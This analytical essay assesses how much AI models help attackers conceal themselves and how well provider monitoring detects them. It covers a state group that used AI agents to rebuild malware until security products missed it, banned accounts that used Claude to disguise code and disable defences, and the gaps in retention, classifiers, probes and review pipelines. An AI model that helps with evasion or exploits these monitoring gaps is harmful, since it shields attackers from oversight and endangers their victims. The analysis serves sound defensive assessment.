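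*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological tests, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training create, obtain and deploy known weapons. That judgement covers the whole project, so it doesn't show how much of the help is with concealment. The review also recommends more trials with people, and a separate score for concealment would be easy to add to them.

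Government institutes have also run biological tests. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 findings in this area cover laboratory protocols and the design of genetic material but, again, not concealment.

### Two tests of evasion

A few tests do isolate a form of concealment, but they measure what a model can do alone, not how much it helps a person. In one, a model has to design DNA fragments that would pass manufacturers' screening for dangerous orders and still assemble into something that works. Mythos Preview could design fragments that met either requirement, but not reliably both. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for only one of ten viruses.

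This evidence about procurement is less reassuring than it looks. The models already get full marks on the criteria for evading the screening, and they lose marks on whether the product would work. Anthropic doubts that the automatic grading is a good measure of real success and plans to retire the test. The test also covers only the contents of an order, so a seller that checks who the customer is may still refuse the order.

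The other test is about computer intrusions. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave 50 challenges to an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken. The model solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (avoiding discovery, avoiding attribution and adapting to defences), compared with 30% on writing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting software flaws.

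The percentages are consistent with the model solving six of just 15 challenges on operational security, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. That range is too wide to conclude that models are especially good at hiding. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that these challenges may have been easier because they required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. They also criticize tests of AI in cyberattacks for concentrating on breaking in and neglecting evasion. Judging by the later system cards, tests in biology neglect evasion too.

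### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Unlike trials with volunteers, a provider's records show what attackers actually ask for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched 13,873 actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques grouped by purpose.

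The largest group was "defense evasion", which appeared in 84.4% of the accounts. About 65% used Claude to disguise malicious code, and 55% used it to bypass, disable or tamper with security software. These percentages are shares of accounts, not of the 13,873 actions.

The 84.4% somewhat overstates the demand for stealth, because the category also includes attacks on the defences themselves, which is different from hiding from them. According to its *Updates* (2026), MITRE split the category into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026, but Guru and colleagues had used the previous version. If disguising code counts as stealth, the share for stealth alone lies between 65% and 84%. That share concerns only hiding software from other software, so it doesn't show how many users wanted to hide their purchases or movements from the police.

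Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points were for the user's intentions, skill and efforts to evade detection, up to 35 for the model's capacity to help, and up to 30 for the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

This increase is worrying, but it doesn't show that models have become better at concealment. It came mostly from people using Claude for work inside networks they had already entered. Requests for help with evasion were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk users, and using Claude to build and disguise malware became slightly less common during the year. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also say that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict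 whether an attack will succeed.

A more basic problem is that the sample includes only people Anthropic caught. Anthropic banned their accounts, then selected the ones with enough detail to analyse. Someone who disguised their purpose well, asked only a few innocent-looking questions or used a local model would not appear, so the sample is a poor basis for estimating how well AI hides attackers.

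The accounts also don't show what the same people would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. We would expect a small gap like this if the model were helping beginners use techniques they didn't know, but there is no comparable figure from before AI.

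### An espionage group that automated evasion

The strongest evidence that models help attackers stay hidden comes from an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian state hackers behind the SolarWinds intrusion. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

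Spies of this kind normally build tools that security products don't recognize, use them until defenders learn to detect them, and then must replace them. This effort helps protect their targets. GTG-20006 gave the work to AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The agents checked whether security products had detected the group's tools and, if so, rebuilt and rechecked them until nothing detected them. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

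The attackers delegated this work to AI agents in a real operation, and its value doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the advice. The work is also largely repetitive, so it helps that agents don't get bored. Anthropic found no use of its most capable models in the cyber operations it describes, so the case doesn't show the most AI could do.

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it gives no before-and-after figures for this group, so the size of the uplift is harder to judge. It says that, "at least in theory", attackers can now get around detections faster than defenders develop them. Russian intelligence could evade security products long before it had Claude, so Claude probably saved the group time and labour more than it added a new ability. Defenders can also look for unusual behaviour on a network instead of known tools. Because the group used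 a hosted model, Anthropic could watch what it did with Claude.

The method also relies on feedback that most attackers lack. The agents could find out whether a tool had triggered a detection, change it and try again. An attacker can't privately test whether a neighbour has become suspicious and keep adjusting his behaviour until she stops worrying, so GTG-20006 is poor evidence about hiding a person, though it is good evidence about hiding software.

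### Old advice and careless people

Sceptics can argue that models add little because advice on avoiding detection is old. Police memoirs, court records, spy novels and extremist manuals all describe how people get caught. Peppin and colleagues make a similar argument about biology. They add that information is only one part of an attack, and that no study they knew of had linked better access to information with success at the later steps.

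A second argument is that attackers are usually exposed because they neglect precautions they already know about. Most of the lone attackers that Schuurman and colleagues studied took no measures to keep their plots secret, and it is hard to believe they didn't know secrecy would help. People skip precautions because they want recognition, are in a hurry, or have grown tired of measures that have seemed unnecessary for months.

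Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking criminal who ran a large operation to harvest passwords and other credentials. Anthropic suspects this person of belonging to the data-theft collective ShinyHunters. The criminal had a capable model available throughout that could have explained why certain choices were unwise, but still exposed the address of one of their own servers along with several access credentials. They also sold stolen payment-card details through a website whose address imitated that of the French national police.

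The best reply is that people also need reminding of things they know. Pilots use checklists for steps they have performed thousands of times. A model could review every message and purchase beforehand, flag a detail that contradicts something from two months ago, and do this as thoroughly on the hundredth day as on the first. If most lapses come from haste and fatigue, these checks would help more than new information.

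I find this plausible for attackers who are already disciplined enough to consult the adviser every time.

 

The reply is much weaker for impulsive attackers, who are least likely to ask before acting. A chatbot also has only the information the user gives it, and someone about to boast to a friend rarely mentions it to the chatbot first. Current models also don't behave much like the vigilant adviser in this argument. Graders of the Mythos Preview trials noted that the model elaborated on users' unworkable ideas without challenging them.

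### Bad advice and false confidence

Advice can also make an attacker easier to catch, which is negative uplift. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 began with optimistic plans and dismissed real operational obstacles, but readily revised the plans when a user objected. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others kept the errors in their plans. Bad advice is therefore most likely to harm the people who most need help with concealment.

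A single mistake by an adviser can outweigh the help they give an attacker in staying hidden. Suppose a plan has ten points at which a lapse would expose the attacker, who has a 95% chance of avoiding a lapse at each. The attacker then has a 60% chance of getting through all ten. An adviser who catches half of the lapses raises that to 78%. If the adviser also introduces one mistake with a one-in-four chance of exposing the attacker, the chance falls to 58%, slightly worse than with no adviser.

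Checking the advice takes time as well. Some of RAND's teams with chatbot B said they had to verify its answers, and one thought it might have slowed them down. Teams with chatbot B averaged 0.56 points lower on viability than teams with only the internet, though this too may be due to chance (p = 0.25).

False confidence could also increase the number of attempts, even if each were more likely to fail, and *b* doesn't capture this. Fear of arrest presumably deters some people, and a reassuring chatbot may persuade them to go ahead. An assessor should count this as a change in the number of attackers, separately from their chance of escape.

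### Surveillance, compartmentalization and procurement

The evidence supports only rough grades. A small uplift raises the chance of escape by less than five percentage points, a moderate one by five to 15, and a large one by more than 15. All three grades assume that no provider intervenes.

How much models help attackers evade surveillance depends on who is watching. The help is probably moderate against security software for a group that can automate the work as GTG-20006 did, and it could be large where defenders rely on recognizing known tools. The main doubt is how well such groups would have done without AI. Models probably help only a little against police, neighbours and relatives. No trial has measured this, and an attacker gets little feedback from the people he is trying to deceive. The help is close to zero for an impulsive attacker.

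Advice on compartmentalization probably helps attackers little, because the principle is simple and the hard part is getting other people to follow it. No published trial has tested this, so a grade of "small" rests mostly on common sense. But a model can also do work that would otherwise require accomplices, which leaves fewer people who could reveal the attack. Anthropic reports that individual criminals and a lone political hacker have sustained campaigns that until recently would have required many skilled people. For technically demanding attacks, this could produce a moderate uplift even if the model gives no advice about secrecy. Trials that give both groups the same number of people can't detect this effect.

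For procurement, the uplift is probably small for professionals, who already have a believable reason to buy what they need, and may be moderate for novices. Anthropic's trials show that models improve written acquisition plans. A model can also make an inexperienced buyer sound more competent, but it can't give him a real employer or laboratory that a seller could verify. Confidence in this grade is low because no trial separated avoiding suspicion from finding the right supplies. Righetti's AI Ops Coach scenario requires a 1.3-fold improvement under his lower figure for novices and a 2.5-fold improvement under his higher one. A moderate uplift in procurement could provide much of the 1.3-fold improvement, but nothing in these trials supports a 2.5-fold improvement.

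## Establishing what the provider can see

The estimates of uplift leave out the provider's monitoring. To include it, an assessor has to estimate *d*, the chance that this monitoring stops an attacker who would otherwise have escaped. Monitoring can help stop an attacker only if the attacker's conversations reveal something, the provider still has the text, and a system or a person examines it. Providers publish a fair amount about their monitoring, but outsiders have checked very little of it.

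### What a request leaves behind

When someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account asks a question, OpenAI keeps the text, any attached files and the model's answer. It also has account information, which lawyers call non-content data. OpenAI's examples include the user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history.

The conversation shows what somebody wants, and the account data helps identify them. Interdiction needs both, because the police need a reason to worry about somebody and a way to find them.

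Businesses often use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs of this traffic can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks on them. If a business has built a public product on the model, OpenAI's customer is the business, and perhaps only the business knows who typed a given prompt.

### How long the records last

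The current terms for consumers are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The table also includes OpenAI's standard terms for API customers.

| Record | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|
| Saved ChatGPT chat | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted ChatGPT chat | Up to 30 more days |
| Temporary ChatGPT chat | Up to 30 days |
| Deleted Claude consumer chat | Up to 30 more days |
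| Claude consumer chat that a system has flagged | Up to two years, and the classification scores up to seven |
| OpenAI API abuse-monitoring log | Up to 30 days |

Both companies can keep records longer than the default 30 days for legal reasons or to deal with abuse, so a user can't count on deletion by then. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that in 2025, a court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased.

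A user who never deletes conversations leaves a history that goes back to the day they joined. For a lone attacker, this history could cover years of preparation, but it helps stop an attack only if something examines it in time. An early flag brings the conversation to someone's attention, and at Anthropic it can also keep the text available in case other evidence turns up a year later.

### The systems that read conversations

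OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) lists the automated tools the company uses to look for violence and other abuse, including classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists.

A classifier is a model that scores text, for instance on how likely it is to contain a threat. Classifiers usually need little enough compute to run on a very large number of conversations, and OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes using them on text, images and audio in real time. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers, so it can assess whether a violent passage belongs to a novel. It also needs more compute, so it would make sense to use one mainly on conversations a classifier has already picked out, although OpenAI doesn't describe the order in which it uses them.

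Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known illegal files. A blocklist is a list of things to stop or flag. Both work well against sexual images of children because offenders keep circulating the same images. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. Hash matching produced 84% of them, and a classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced 13%.

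Fingerprint matching could catch a user who uploads a well-known extremist manual, but it would miss a person who describes his own attack plan, because his text isn't on any list of known material. To detect him, a provider has to rely on classifiers and reasoning models, which make more mistakes than matching does.

The model's internal activity is another possible source of evidence. While a model processes a request, it computes a large set of numbers, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize patterns in them that tend to accompany dangerous subjects. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already done most of what is needed. A probe might also pick up the meaning of an oddly worded request. OpenAI's April list doesn't mention probes, so it provides no basis for raising an estimate of *d* because of them.

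### When a person looks

A person normally sees a conversation only after an automated system has flagged it. In OpenAI's April account, a trained reviewer then reads the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, because the system can detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. The reviewer can dismiss the case, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass it on. The smaller number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a more thorough investigation, in which OpenAI assesses the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

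The criteria for this last step are deliberately flexible, because users may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Someone who keeps the most incriminating details out of the chat can therefore still come to an investigator's attention.

The arrangement's weakness is that each stage receives only what the previous one passes on. Suppose automated systems flag half of the attackers who would otherwise escape, reviewers recognize 70% of those, and investigators refer 80% of what they get. The police then learn of 28% of these attackers. If they find and stop half of that group in time, *d* is 14%. That would fall just short of the one in six needed to cancel a rise in the chance of escape from 50% to 60%, even though no single stage performed badly. OpenAI hasn't published the real percentages.

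Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. It's unlikely that people examined most of these closely, so automated systems probably made most of the decisions. The total is weak evidence about attackers, because it also includes bans for breaking the terms of service and the rules about which countries may use Claude. But if a system bans a dangerous user and no person ever reads the conversation, the company removes the account without learning anything it could tell the police.

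Companies also limit their own staff's access to conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* covers the business data that the company keeps when customers use its strongest models. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after a conversation is flagged, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Rules like these protect customers from curious employees, but they also mean that a conversation no system has flagged will probably go unread.

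### Linking accounts to one user

Some attackers use several accounts, and groups nearly always do. OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to detect new ones. It doesn't explain in detail how it recognizes these accounts, but its case reports show some of the evidence.

Registration details are one kind of information the provider can see. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. Phone numbers could help too, though OpenAI removes a phone number 30 days after a user deletes an account, unless it had disabled the account for a violation.

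Providers can also use evidence from activity outside their own services. OpenAI (2025) connected a set of accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw them posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel used by those groups, and it judged that one operator was managing several of the accounts. The wording of requests can help too. For one of the two Chinese influence campaigns in its June 2026 report, OpenAI relied on the language of the prompts, vocabulary typical of China's public security system, and posts on X that contained text its models had written.

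This evidence can be enough to ban a cluster of accounts but not to find the people behind them. In that campaign, OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. These cases are also all successes, so we can't tell from them how many connections investigators missed. None of this matters much for a lone attacker with one account, because there are no other accounts to link.

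### Why a chat can reveal more than a search or a purchase

Suppose a man buys a large rucksack, looks up when a stadium opens and asks for a week off work. The shop, the search engine and the employer each see something ordinary. If he asks a chatbot to check his plan, he may explain all three at once, because the advice depends on how they fit together, and he may also say what the plan is for. The provider would then have the purpose and the connections that an investigator would otherwise have to work out from scattered records.

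Users who get a helpful answer also tend to come back with the next problem, sometimes for weeks. Unlike a seller who sees only a single purchase, the provider can see whether a user's vague anger is turning into a plan with dates and places.

How much attackers disclose is less certain. The Chinese social-media workers revealed their aims in reports for their superiors, which a person acting alone would have no reason to write. The best reason to expect disclosure is that tailored advice depends on it. *b* and *d* therefore tend to rise together, so an assessor who gives a high estimate of tailored help shouldn't also assume that the provider learned nothing.

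A purchase is better evidence than a chatbot conversation in one respect, because it shows that somebody has acted. People tell chatbots about fantasies, plots for novels and passing grudges, and the provider usually can't check any of it. The evidence is most convincing when someone has both stated a purpose and made real preparations. But the provider generally knows only about the stated purpose and the shop only about the purchase, so nobody connects them unless one of the two contacts the police.

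### When each message looks harmless

A provider can also learn something from a series of messages that are innocent on their own. Suppose each of four questions is five times as common among people planning an attack as among other users. Any one of them is weak evidence, but if the questions were independent, all four together would be 625 times as common among the planners (5 × 5 × 5 × 5).

The four questions are not independent. A thriller writer or a stadium's security manager might ask all four for the same good reason, so the real figure would be much lower. The pattern still makes it worthwhile to read the rest of the conversation, where a thriller writer, for example, will probably also have asked about dialogue.

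OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples of behaviour that a provider may recognize only across several interactions: repeatedly testing a model's safeguards, coordinating across accounts, and presenting a threat as routine research. Anthropic adds state espionage and data extortion, in which an operation consists of many small technical tasks that a legitimate programmer might also request.

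The provider can make these comparisons only if it still has the earlier messages. Keeping them for 30 days is reasonable for many computer intrusions. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a criminal who went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A virus project that takes many months would run well past that limit. However, the 30-day limit applies mainly to business traffic, and a lone attacker is more likely to have a consumer account with a saved history.

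### Requests from the state

A provider monitors conversations on its own service to enforce its own rules. Unlike state surveillance, this monitoring doesn't itself give the police access to the conversations. The police receive data if the company makes a referral or if they request it.

OpenAI requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it gives American authorities non-content data, such as a name or payment record. For content, meaning what the user typed or uploaded and what the model answered, it requires a warrant or equivalent. In an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, it may disclose data without these documents if it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm. The police can also ask it to preserve data for 90 days, with a possible 90-day extension, while they obtain the legal papers. OpenAI notifies the user before it discloses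 anything, unless the law forbids notice or an exceptional situation, such as an emergency, makes notice dangerous.

The first-half figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and the earlier ones from its half-yearly reports.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
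| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half. More people were using ChatGPT and more detectives had presumably thought of asking, so the increase doesn't measure how many criminals use it. The figures also cover crimes of every kind and exclude American national-security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI's range was 0 to 249. Anthropic received far fewer ordinary requests in the same six months: 20 for non-content data, two for content and no emergency requests.

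These numbers are still tiny for a service of ChatGPT's size, and most of the requests probably have little to do with interdiction. OpenAI asks the police to identify the account unambiguously, so they normally need a suspect, or at least an account, before they make a request. Emergency requests come closest to stopping an attack in progress. OpenAI received ten of these in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, but it doesn't explain what happened with the other nine. By comparison, it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content.

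A data request is therefore unlikely to lead the police to an attacker whom nobody suspects. The provider has to notice him and decide to refer him, and the table doesn't count referrals.

### Where providers see less

The largest deliberate gap in what providers can see is zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let another company store their clients' information, so providers offer this option to some of them. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which American law requires it to report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the option has never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans. It therefore hardly matters for an impulsive lone attacker with a personal account.

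Under zero retention, automated systems can still examine each request as it comes in, but they can't compare it with earlier ones. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that this was too little for its most capable models and required every business that used them to accept 30 days' retention. Many businesses declined to use its Fable 5 model as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with secret questions, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5.

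Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September and released as a public beta in November. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan them for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. When the software finds something, the customer gets the details. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data, Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

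This moves the decision to act from the provider to the customer. That may be an improvement when the attacker is an insider, because an employer knows what an employee is supposed to be working on and can talk to them in person. It is less reassuring when the customer has no competent security staff or is itself the attacker.

OpenAI has a similar scheme, Private Safety Processing, which tells its staff the type and severity of suspicious activity without showing them the content, so they can decide whether to act against the customer. To investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models, after written notice, and to let people read what its classifiers flag. But it is testing a product that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных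 запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says the processing takes place in isolated hardware, with verifiable controls restricting access.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's software may still be able to read data that its employees can't see. The paper's complaint is about privacy, but this access is also what allows these schemes to detect anything. The paper adds that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Until someone tests these designs, an assessor can't say how much detection is still possible when nobody at the provider can read a flagged conversation.

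A user may also get access to a model through a company other than its developer. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud company runs the new safeguards and the data stays in its environment. The cloud company is then the provider in the sense used here, so what matters is what it can see and whether it acts.

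When an attacker uses stolen credentials, the account data points to the victim. According to Anthropic's September report, criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters used one company's stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic says such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. If the provider or the victim keeps the content of that traffic, they can still see what the intruder is doing, even if they can't identify him.

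Finally, an operation can involve several providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that asked ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other models. OpenAI saw the prompts, and the other provider could have seen the videos. Using several providers weakens one of the main advantages of chat as evidence, that it brings the steps of a plan together in one place.

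Most of these gaps help organized groups and state services, which are more likely to have business accounts, stolen credentials or a reason to use several models. These attackers are also the most likely to be limited by their ability to stay hidden.

### Sharing between providers

Providers can learn some of what they can't see themselves by sharing findings with one another. Anthropic gets some of its leads from intelligence partners and public sources, and it shares findings with other investigators and governments. OpenAI publishes its case reports partly so that other companies can recognize the same behaviour. In the phishing case, the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already written about the groups involved, so OpenAI could compare the accounts on its service with their reports. OpenAI also works through the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by AI companies,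 and the Tech Coalition, an alliance against the sexual abuse of children online.

Sharing works best when providers have something exact to compare, such as the fingerprint of an image or an address that has sent phishing messages. Spies and fraud rings leave many such traces and reuse them, so a warning from one provider can help another even if it arrives months later. A lone attacker's plan gives providers nothing comparable to share until one of them has read and understood the conversation. At that point, telling the police would usually do more good than telling another provider.

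Sharing also requires one provider to notice the operation first. If it looks harmless to every provider, none of them has a reason to contact the others, and pooling everyone's conversations to find it would destroy the privacy of all their other users. OpenAI and Anthropic describe sharing the results of investigations, but neither describes a common register of banned users. Sharing therefore probably raises *d* by a useful amount for groups that keep coming back, and by very little for a person who plans a single attack.

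## Calculating how many flagged users are dangerous

When an automated system flags a conversation, the provider doesn't yet know whether the user is planning an attack or writing a crime novel. Precision is the share of flagged users who are dangerous. It can be very low even for an accurate detector, because almost all users are harmless.

### Bayes' theorem

Precision depends on three quantities. The base rate, *r*, is the share of all users who are dangerous, before any evidence about an individual. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of dangerous users whom the detector flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless users whom it flags. Dividing the dangerous users with a flag by all the users with a flag gives

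precision = (*r* × *s*) / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the chance that a dangerous user is flagged into the chance that a flagged user is dangerous. The two are easy to confuse, but a detector that flags 99% of dangerous users can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

A hypothetical service has a billion users, 100 of them dangerous. Its detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 99 of the dangerous users and about a million harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.01%, or one dangerous user in roughly 10,000 flags.

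When dangerous users are this rare, precision is roughly *r* × *s* / *f*. With perfect sensitivity, the system would flag one more attacker and precision would barely change, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision tenfold. Engineers can therefore improve precision much more by reducing false alarms than by increasing sensitivity.

### Checking the flagged users again

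A provider can pass flagged users through further checks by better classifiers, reviewers and investigators. Suppose a second and a third stage each flag 90% of the dangerous users they receive and 1% of the harmless ones.

| After | Dangerous users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 99 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Second stage | 89 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
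| Third stage | 80 | 100 | 45% |

The odds start at one dangerous user to ten million harmless ones. This works so well because each stage multiplies those odds by its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, which is 990 for the first stage and 90 for each of the others. However, the two later stages miss 19 of the dangerous users whom the first stage found.

The calculation assumes that the stages err independently, meaning that a harmless user wrongly flagged by the first stage is no more likely than any other harmless user to be flagged by the second. This is rarely true. If certain words in a novelist's scene about a bomb in a stadium trigger the first classifier, a second classifier that reacts to the same words will flag the scene too. In the extreme case, the later stages flag everyone the first one flagged, and all of the million harmless users remain.

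Less extreme overlap also lowers precision a lot. Suppose that 20,000 of the million harmless users write things that closely resemble a real plan, and that each later stage flags half of them and no one else. The second stage then flags 10,000 of the million, which matches the 1% in the table. But the third stage flags half of those 10,000, leaving 5,000 harmless users instead of 100. Precision is about 1.6% instead of 45%, even though each later stage would have a false-positive rate of 1% if tested separately on the first stage's false flags.

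Later stages should therefore use different evidence, or at least a different kind of detector. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of detectors that Anthropic uses to block requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Pairing a separate classifier with a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, stopped more attacks than pairing two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier also agreed less with each other than the two classifiers did. They measured this agreement on attempts to get around the safeguards, so it is better evidence about missed attacks than about false flags.

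Research in a neighbouring field, prompt injection, provides direct evidence of detectors reacting to the wrong features. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a standard probe flagged a median of 80% of one set of harmless examples matched to the attacks, and 98% of a set of look-alikes. Training with matched harmless examples cut these rates to 17% and 11%, while the probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. A different classifier trained on the standard data made most of the same mistakes, so a provider that trains all its stages on similar data should expect them to fail together.

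### Counting users instead of queries

Most published error rates are for single queries or exchanges, but providers ban or report users. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.05% per query and its errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries a year has a 39% chance of at least one false flag in that year. In practice, errors cluster on people with unusual jobs or hobbies, so fewer people would get false flags, but some of them would get many.

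Counting users instead of messages also raises the detection rate, because the detector has many chances to catch each attacker. If it recognizes only one in ten of an attacker's revealing messages, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one out of 20. The base rate changes too. If each of a billion users sends 1,000 messages and each of the 100 dangerous ones sends 20 revealing messages, only two messages in a billion are revealing, but one user in ten million is dangerous. An assessor who combines a false-positive rate per message with a base rate per user will get a meaningless answer.

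OpenAI treats conversations and users separately, at least for hacking. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 lists a conversation monitor and "actor level enforcement", which concerns the user, as different safeguards.

Combining evidence over several weeks can make a weak detector useful. Suppose a detector flags half of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones each week. One week's flags would include ten million harmless people. If the provider acts only on users flagged in at least four of eight weeks, and flags are independent from week to week, it would act on 64 of the 100 dangerous users and about 680 harmless ones, a precision of 9%.

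This result again depends mostly on the assumption that each week's evidence is independent. If one harmless user in 100,000 is writing a thriller and looks like an attacker to the detector every week, another 6,400 people reach the threshold and precision falls to 0.9%. The provider learns little from reading another chapter. New kinds of evidence help more, such as a sign that the user has started buying things.

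Waiting is also risky, especially with impulsive attackers, who may act before the fourth flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes a detector useless, and it analyses policies for how long to wait before responding.

### Common and rare offences

The base rate varies widely between offences. Suppose one user in 1,000 attempts some kind of fraud. The detector from the invented example would then flag 990,000 fraudsters and about a million honest users, a precision of 50% after one stage. A second stage would raise it to 99%. Precision is higher here because fraud is more common than the offence in the earlier example, while the detector's accuracy is unchanged.

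Mass-casualty planning is at the other extreme. Righetti estimates that 0.01 per million people without a science degree would try to cause an epidemic in a given year, or ten people among a billion users. His estimate for people with PhDs in laboratory biology is 30 times higher, but legitimate biologists also ask more questions that look dangerous. If the false-positive rate among them were 17 times higher, as it was for graduate-level compared with general chemistry questions in one of the tests below, a flagged biologist would be less than twice as likely to be dangerous as a flagged user without a science degree.

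Sexual abuse of children is much more common than either kind of mass-casualty plot. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the clearing house NCMEC in the first half of 2026. The number of offenders may be lower, because OpenAI has previously said that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content. But even a tenth as many users as reports would far exceed any plausible number of people planning massacres with ChatGPT.

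The base rate in a laboratory test can be just as misleading. If 1% of the test cases are attacks, a detector with 99% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a precision of 91% in the test, but its precision on the invented service, where attacks are much rarer, is still 0.01%.

### Intrusion detection and the hunt for terrorists

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied Bayes' theorem to the same problem in software that watches computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging a positive test. Its example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

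Axelsson then imagines a small office network that produces a million log entries a day, grouped into 100,000 events of ten entries each, and assumes that two of those events are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless events, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are real. Missing some intrusions affects this percentage much less. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduces the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%.

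Several of the detectors Axelsson examined had published false-positive rates between ten and 1,000 times too high for this network, although a few came close to what he wanted. He chose ten log entries per event partly for convenience. He acknowledges an unsolved "unit of analysis" problem, which is how much data a detector must process before anyone can say it has missed an intrusion. Providers have the same problem when they decide whether to judge a message, a conversation or a year of a user's history.

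Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships also suggested to him that most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. Nobody had run such experiments on network security, but the finding is worrying for a reviewer who sees 10,000 harmless users for each dangerous one.

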